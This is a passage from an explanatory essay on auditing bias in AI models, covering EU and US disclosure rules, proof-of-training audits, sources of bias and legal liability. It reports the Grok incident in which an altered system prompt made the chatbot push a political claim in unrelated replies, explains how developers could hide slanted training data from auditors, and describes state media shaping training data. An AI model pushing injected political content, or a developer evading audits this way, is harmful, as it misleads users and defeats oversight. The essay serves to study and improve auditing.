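Providers have had to publish a summary for new models since August 2025, but they were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the providers that hadn't published one.

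The EU's AI Office gained the power to investigate and punish providers on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining this power.

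The prospect of fines seems to have led developers to publish more summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on August 7, and the group had found 80 by December. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which keeps the count up to date, also lists 46 models that the group thinks should have a summary but don't. According to the page, the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. Some models can legally go without a summary for now, because those already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to publish one, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

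The lab grades each summary from A+ to F on how clear and complete it is (transparency) and on how much people can do with it (usefulness):

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

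Small and open developers take most of the top places. The grades largely reflect whether copyright holders and others can use the summary to exercise their rights, so an A doesn't mean that a model's data are balanced, or even that the summary would help someone check whether they are.

### Data rules for high-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act deals directly with bias in data. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to correct the biases they find. Providers don't have to publish the results, but regulators can ask to see the documentation.

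The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in May, and Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the resulting package includes revised timelines. In the spring, lawmakers were negotiating a delay until December 2027.

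Even when these duties apply, they will cover few of the leanings discussed here. Favouring higher welfare spending doesn't make a chatbot high-risk, and it isn't discrimination. The company has to publish a summary of its sources but doesn't have to examine them for political bias.

### US federal rules on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

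A vendor can show it has been open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results or similar documents. The order tells officials to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

Under guidance the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, agencies should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies that need more can ask about the vendor's training activities, its tests for bias and the controls it has added to the model. A data card could describe the political make-up of the training data, but the guidance doesn't require that, and a vendor can supply a model card instead.

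These rules therefore concern a model's outputs and instructions much more than its data. This makes some sense for a buyer, who cares how a system behaves and can cancel the contract. But judging outputs raises the problem of standards, since a model can pass Anthropic's test of even-handedness and do badly on another. A vendor can also disclose its entire system prompt without revealing anything about leanings in the weights. The word "intentionally" narrows the second principle further, because it's hard to apply to a leaning that nobody chose.

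### Can anyone check a disclosure?

Maynard points out that every figure in the EU summaries is self-reported and unaudited. A website owner can see in her server logs that OpenAI's crawler visited, but not whether the company trained on her pages. Lawsuits sometimes reveal more. Johnston notes that litigation exposed Anthropic's use of pirated book collections, which its California summary doesn't specifically mention. A regulator can demand documents, but would still have to trust that they describe the model on sale.

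Researchers have proposed a stronger check, in which the developer proves that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, whose simpler checks on published checkpoints came up earlier, set out the general scheme in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer divides the training run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. For every segment it publishes a hash of the data, the code and the checkpoint. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but the developer can't later substitute a different file without changing the hash.
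2. The developer also fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data by a rule it can't manipulate.
3. After training, an auditor picks some segments at random. The developer hands over the data and checkpoints for those segments, and she confirms that they match the hashes.
4. She repeats the training for each segment, starting from its first checkpoint, and compares her result with the developer's next checkpoint.
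5. She checks that the final checkpoint is the model that customers use.

If the developer secretly added slanted articles to a segment, the auditor's version will usually differ from the developer's, because she trained only on the declared data.

An auditor who wants to catch smaller amounts of cheating must repeat more of the training run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer cheated in 10 of them. If she repeats 50 segments, she has about a 60% chance of missing all 10. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she must repeat about 260, which takes roughly a quarter of the original computing. If the developer cheated in only one segment, she must repeat 950 for the same chance of catching it.

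This is less of a problem for auditing values, because fine-tuning can change a model's stances quickly and uses far less computing than pretraining. An auditor could repeat all of the fine-tuning and only sample the pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the model generates its own answers as it trains, and the developer would also have to store those answers and publish hashes of them.

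Rounding creates a second problem. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over many training steps. The auditor therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a developer could try to hide a small change within that tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that the developer can record its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different type of chip gets identical results. They tested this on fairly small models, and the method takes extra time and storage.

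Choi and colleagues' test takes less computation than repeating the training. It measures how well a checkpoint predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on. The test can expose a company that falsely claims to have trained on a balanced set of articles. It's much worse at catching a company that trained on slanted articles and left them off the list, because an auditor can't test for articles that aren't listed.

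Someone also has to see the data, which companies like xAI want to avoid. A developer could open its records to one trusted auditor instead of the public. It could also, in principle, supply a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the model correctly on the committed data. But when Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights and trains for many steps.

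Even a perfect proof that these preference pairs produced these weights wouldn't show who rated the pairs, which model wrote the answers or what the developer had filtered out beforehand, all of which matter for auditing values. Neither California's list of subjects nor the EU's template includes hashes. A developer that didn't publish hashes during training can't do so convincingly afterwards, because it could have chosen which files to hash.

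### What each level of disclosure would let an auditor find

Assuming that the disclosure is accurate, its value depends mainly on how close it gets to the data themselves:

| Disclosure | What an auditor could find | What she would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of named sources | Whether well-known outlets from one side dominate, and which models wrote synthetic data | What the texts say, and how much of each source the developer used |
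| Statistics on content | The balance of stances on chosen issues at each training stage, and the value gap in preference data | Errors in the developer's classifier, and leanings nobody thought to measure |
| Searchable data | Whether a slogan or argument occurs, how often, and in what context | Leanings she doesn't think to search for, and which texts affected the model |
| Full data, with records of how the developer made them | Anything she can find by drawing random samples, tracing influence or retraining | Effects too expensive to test by retraining |

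GPT-6 Astra's EU summary covers only part of what the first row of the table describes. It names Common Crawl and three of the models used to produce the synthetic data, but no websites. The Open Source AI Definition would require a much more detailed description of the data, but it doesn't require developers to release the data either.

The second row deserves more attention from legislators than it has had. A company could report that 67% of its fine-tuning examples on contested issues support the policy in question, as Bhatia and colleagues found for Alpaca, without telling competitors where it got the examples. This would serve the public's interest in bias better than a list of broad source types, and it would reveal less about how the company built its model. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check the figure by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen examples.

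## Bias with no identifiable author

A model can become biased without anyone intending it. The people who assembled the Alpaca dataset showed no sign of wanting to influence views on immigration, yet Bhatia and colleagues found that one of their models expressed more support for immigration after training on Alpaca. Responsibility for such a bias is hard to assign, and an auditor can easily mistake it for a deliberate one.

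### Four origins of bias

The simplest case is a bias that someone wrote in. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text told the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI could read the instruction, see when it was added, and delete it without retraining the model.

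Whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts. But Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI didn't disclose who was responsible, so outsiders know roughly what the instruction did but not who wanted it or why. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI didn't at first clarify whether the same change had also caused Grok to question the death toll of the Holocaust.

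A bias can also be the unintended effect of a design choice. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial program that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program doesn't take race into account. It predicts how much each patient's care will cost, on the assumption that expensive patients need the most help. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

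The bias came from using cost as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it was heavily biased when judged by illness. When a simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until patients at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

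To confirm the cause, the researchers trained new versions of the program that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Predicting a mixture of cost and health reduced the bias by 84%.

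Sometimes an outside party shapes the source material without working on the model itself. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. In the search, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, overlapped substantially with such news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

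The researchers then continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. Answers from commercial models fit this finding. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

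Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media, so Waight and colleagues can't prove that the state media caused this difference. They argue that this explanation best fits their six studies taken together, and that the mechanism "does not necessarily require intent". The Chinese government certainly meant to influence its readers, but it may not have been thinking about chatbots.

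In the fourth case, nobody intends the bias. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings trained on a huge crawl of the web. They measured how much closer the names of 50 occupations were to female words than to male ones, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US statistics. Many people had written independently about the nurses and engineers they knew or imagined, and the embeddings reflected the overall pattern.

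A model can be more biased than the people who wrote its training text. Suppose that 60% of the training texts about an unnamed engineer use "he" and 40% use "she". A model that learns these frequencies exactly will give "he" a probability of 60%. If its developer sets it to always choose the most probable word, it will write "he" every time. The developer may have chosen that setting only to get consistent answers.

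As that example suggests, one model can have biases from several sources, which can be hard to separate. Waight and colleagues also trained their model on ordinary Chinese web pages, after removing the state-coordinated text they could identify. This also made its answers somewhat more favourable to the government. The pages may reflect their writers' own opinions, or censorship may have removed critical pages before anyone could collect them.

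### Bias without a biased rule

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from trying to turn something human into a quantity a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because they differ from the users its designers had in mind. One of their examples is educational software that rewards competition but is used by students whose culture values cooperation.

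"Bias in Computer Systems" reserves the word "bias" for systematic and unfair discrimination, which is narrower than the neutral sense of a lean relative to a standard. Its categories do not separate intentional from unintentional bias. Pre-existing bias can enter a system deliberately or without anyone noticing, so the category covers both the person who edited Grok's prompt and the millions of people who wrote about nurses. The health program combines a pre-existing inequality in care with a technical decision to measure need in dollars.

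The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2020 that a system can be biased without containing any biased rule. For example, a program might decide whether to offer someone a computer course by finding the five most similar people in its records and making the same decision that was made for most of them. If employers in the past rarely offered such courses to older people, the program will rarely do so either. Yet no line of its code mentions age, and it stores no statement that older people are bad with computers.

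Deleting age from the records may not help, since other details can reveal it, and the health program was biased even though it excluded race. By Johnson's argument, an auditor who finds no biased rule, or no single partisan feature in a model's activity, has only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Nissenbaum also wrote in 1996 about why people so rarely answer for the harm that computers do. One reason she gave was the problem of many hands. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, several of them fatal. Programmers had made errors, engineers had left out safety devices that earlier models had, and managers had been slow to believe reports of accidents. With so many contributors, it was hard to find one person who had both caused the harm and made the decision that led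 to it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise observes that computer-related disasters seldom result from a single mistake.

Nissenbaum thought that people were too quick to conclude that nobody was to blame. She listed excuses that encourage this conclusion, such as treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer itself.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control to act differently. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly but couldn't have predicted what it would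 learn, and the operator didn't tell it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because the decision to sell a biased model is often the most important one. His lift also keeps learning after installation, whereas a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so its developer can question the same model that customers will use.

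In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues against the idea that nobody can understand these systems well enough to answer for them. Kroll points out that a company that puts a system to use has already judged it adequate for some purpose, and that others can examine the reasons for that judgement. Kroll writes that calling the system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still expect them to meet a standard of care.

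Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, uses moral philosophy to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology, so a machine's ability to learn doesn't create a responsibility gap. Some other philosophers go further and argue that too many people are responsible in these cases.

The four cases don't all support the same side. The Grok case leaves no gap in responsibility, because somebody changed the prompt and xAI was responsible for a review process that a single person could apparently get around.

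Kroll's argument applies well to the health program, because its designers could have known about the bias and a reasonable standard of care would have required them to check for it. The case resembles Matthias's gap in that the designers excluded race and didn't foresee the result. But they chose what the program would predict, and according to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The manufacturer also had the data to compare its scores with patients' illnesses, as it showed when it repeated the analysis.

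A developer decides whether to train on Chinese web pages, but it can't easily remove the state's influence from them. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state media came from a known government or news website, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them. It would be unfair to blame a developer for everything this text did to its model, at least before anyone had described the effect. Now that the research is public, developers have less excuse for not comparing their models' answers in Chinese and English.

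Matthias comes closest to being right about bias that arises from writers' habits. Someone who wrote truthfully about her male dentist did nothing wrong, and a developer couldn't have found a large English corpus without such patterns. No one is to blame for the origin of this bias, but whoever decided to release the model could have tested it for a well-known association first. A responsibility gap exists only where a developer couldn't reasonably have found the bias with the tests of the time, as may happen when a model inherits traits from another model through harmless-looking data.

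### What an audit can infer about intent

The same lean in the weights can come from a plan or an accident. A developer who wanted a model to favour immigration could have written supportive examples by hand, and could have got much the same result by downloading Alpaca without reading it. An auditor can still ask how much more likely her evidence would be if the lean were planned. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

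Odds of a plan after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planned) / P(evidence if accidental)

Suppose an auditor assumes that developers plan one political lean in ten, so the odds that a given lean was planned are 1 to 9. She then finds that a chatbot scores left of centre on the Political Compass Test. She would expect this score in 90% of planned cases, but also in 60% of accidental ones, because models from rival companies tend to score that way. The odds rise only to 1.5 to 9, so the probability goes from 10% to about 14%.

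If an auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a chatbot's bias was planned, one observation can change that estimate sharply. She might expect a chatbot to suddenly start discussing one political topic in replies about sport in 50% of planned cases and 1% of accidental ones. Seeing this would raise the odds of a planned bias to 50 to 9, or about 85%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an abrupt or very specific bias suggests a decision. A bias that many companies' models share is weak evidence of any one company's motives. DeepSeek R1's refusals are specific enough to suggest a choice in training, but they don't show whether DeepSeek's staff agreed with the government or merely obeyed it.

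Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the program, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it was trained to predict. This let them establish how the bias arose, but they had only some indirect evidence of what the designers were thinking. Companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies had all built programs that predict cost, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used ones by how well they predicted it. A designer could therefore have chosen to predict cost because it was the usual practice in the industry, without any hidden motive.

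Intent can also change while the weights stay the same. Before 2019, the manufacturer seems not to have known about the bias. If it had read the study and kept selling the program unchanged, the harm to Black patients would no longer have been an oversight. To judge intent, an auditor therefore has to find out what people knew and when.

### Records of developers' decisions

This evidence has to come from records, such as a developer's notes on why it chose its data, its instructions to raters, and its logs of who changed what. The table lists the records that would help most in each of the four cases.

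| Case | What the system or its data can show | What a record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt | The wording of the instruction | Who changed it, who approved it and what reason they gave |
| Health program | That it predicts cost | Which other targets the designers considered, and whether they compared results by race |
| State media | Matching passages in the data, and different answers in Chinese and English | Why the developer kept or removed certain sources, and what its tests in Chinese found |
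| Writers' habits | Associations between words | Whether the developer measured them before release, and what it decided to do |

Kroll recommends that policies require developers to record and disclose their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking a system adequate. Careful software companies already do some of this when they write design documents, have colleagues review them, and keep the tests the finished program must pass. If the health program's designers had been required to write down why cost was a good measure of need, and for whom, a reviewer might well have asked about patients who can't easily get care.

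Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, doubts that documents are enough. Official reports tend to present the final decision and leave out the alternatives that developers argued about. Interviews after the fact have the same weakness. Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", in which an observer records the developers' daily work as they build the model. To try this, Wu followed a team at a non-governmental organisation from October to December 2023 as it built an AI system to summarise international conferences. Wu attended meetings, visited the team's laboratory in Belgrade, read its code and interviewed its members.

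An observer could notice that a team chose a dataset because it was free, or that someone raised a worry about bias and a manager dismissed it. But observation would be hard at a leading AI company, where hundreds of people work on a model and much of their work is secret. People may also behave differently when someone is taking notes. A more realistic study might place an observer only in the teams that select fine-tuning data and write instructions for raters, since those decisions can change a model's stances quickly.

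The European Union's AI Act already requires some records of this kind. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, how they obtained and selected the data, and any methods they used to detect bias. They must give it to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. The documentation covers more than the public summaries of training content, though its usefulness depends on how much detail the office insists on.

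A record can also be false. The person who altered Grok's prompt bypassed the review that should have produced an accurate one. Publishing a hash of each log entry on the day it is made would prevent a company from changing the entry later without detection, but the original entry could still be misleading. And if courts punish only deliberate bias, a company has a reason to write down as little as possible, because its notes could be used as evidence against it.

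### Liability without intent

Courts often have to decide who should pay for a harm when they can't establish who is to blame. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that these two questions need different information and that answering one doesn't settle the other. A company can owe compensation for a bias that nobody there intended. Nissenbaum similarly called in 1996 for strict liability for defective software, under which the producer pays whether or not it was careless.

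Discrimination law has long addressed unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for jobs that people were doing well without them. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the workers didn't have to prove that the company intended this. Under the current statute, a worker must show that a particular practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

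In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim about unequal effects to continue.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing this kind of liability, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unequal effects in federally funded programmes. Neither step repeals the employment statute, so workers can still sue. Patients are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over unequal effects alone under Title VI, the main civil rights law for federally funded services. A patient whom the cost-based health program passed over might therefore struggle to bring a case, even though Obermeyer and colleagues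 had found a less discriminatory alternative.

In the European Union, the equivalent is indirect discrimination. A rule that looks neutral but disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The person affected doesn't have to prove intent, and the prohibition covers healthcare as well as employment.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injuries from a defective AI system without proving that its maker was careless. If the maker doesn't hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. But the directive covers only physical and psychological injury, damaged property and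 lost data, so discrimination by itself isn't enough for a claim. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

These rules barely cover a chatbot's political lean. Political opinion isn't a protected characteristic in US federal employment law or in the EU's main equality directives, and reading a slanted answer usually causes no injury that a court would recognise. The US order on "unbiased AI" does cover political slant, but only when it is intentional. That would include the change to Grok's prompt if the company had approved it.

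An alternative is to place duties on whoever releases a system, regardless of where its biases came from, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. Whoever releases a model can test it, delay it or warn its users, which the people who wrote its training data cannot do. But when one company releases open weights and another fine-tunes them, it may be unclear which should have found a bias, and a small company may not be able to afford the tests.

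### Fault without a neutral baseline

A more basic objection is that nobody can be at fault for departing from neutrality if no neutral position exists. The occupations that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied are an example. An embedding that associates nurses with women is accurate if the standard is the US workforce, but biased if the standard is treating both sexes alike. Removing the association would satisfy the second standard and violate the first, so someone could accuse the developer of bias either way.

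The objection is weaker for the health program. The hospital wanted to help patients with complex health needs, so illness was a better standard than cost for judging the program. A system's purpose, when it is clear, often provides the baseline. Discrimination law provides another by naming the groups that a court must compare. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and no legislature has decided how often it should agree with each political party.

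Even with an agreed baseline, correcting a bias can do harm. Kroll gives the example of a credit-scoring system that underrates a minority group. Raising everyone's score in that group could lead to loans for people who can't repay them, and their defaults could leave the group worse off. The lender would have to find out why the scores were too low before changing them.

The most workable baseline for political leanings may be a standard that the developer itself has announced, such as Apertus's charter of values or Anthropic's test for even-handedness. If the model departs from that standard, an auditor can say that the developer didn't deliver what it promised, without having to prove a motive or define true neutrality. But a developer could choose a standard that its model already meets, so the auditor should also report how the model does on at least one standard that the developer didn't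 choose.
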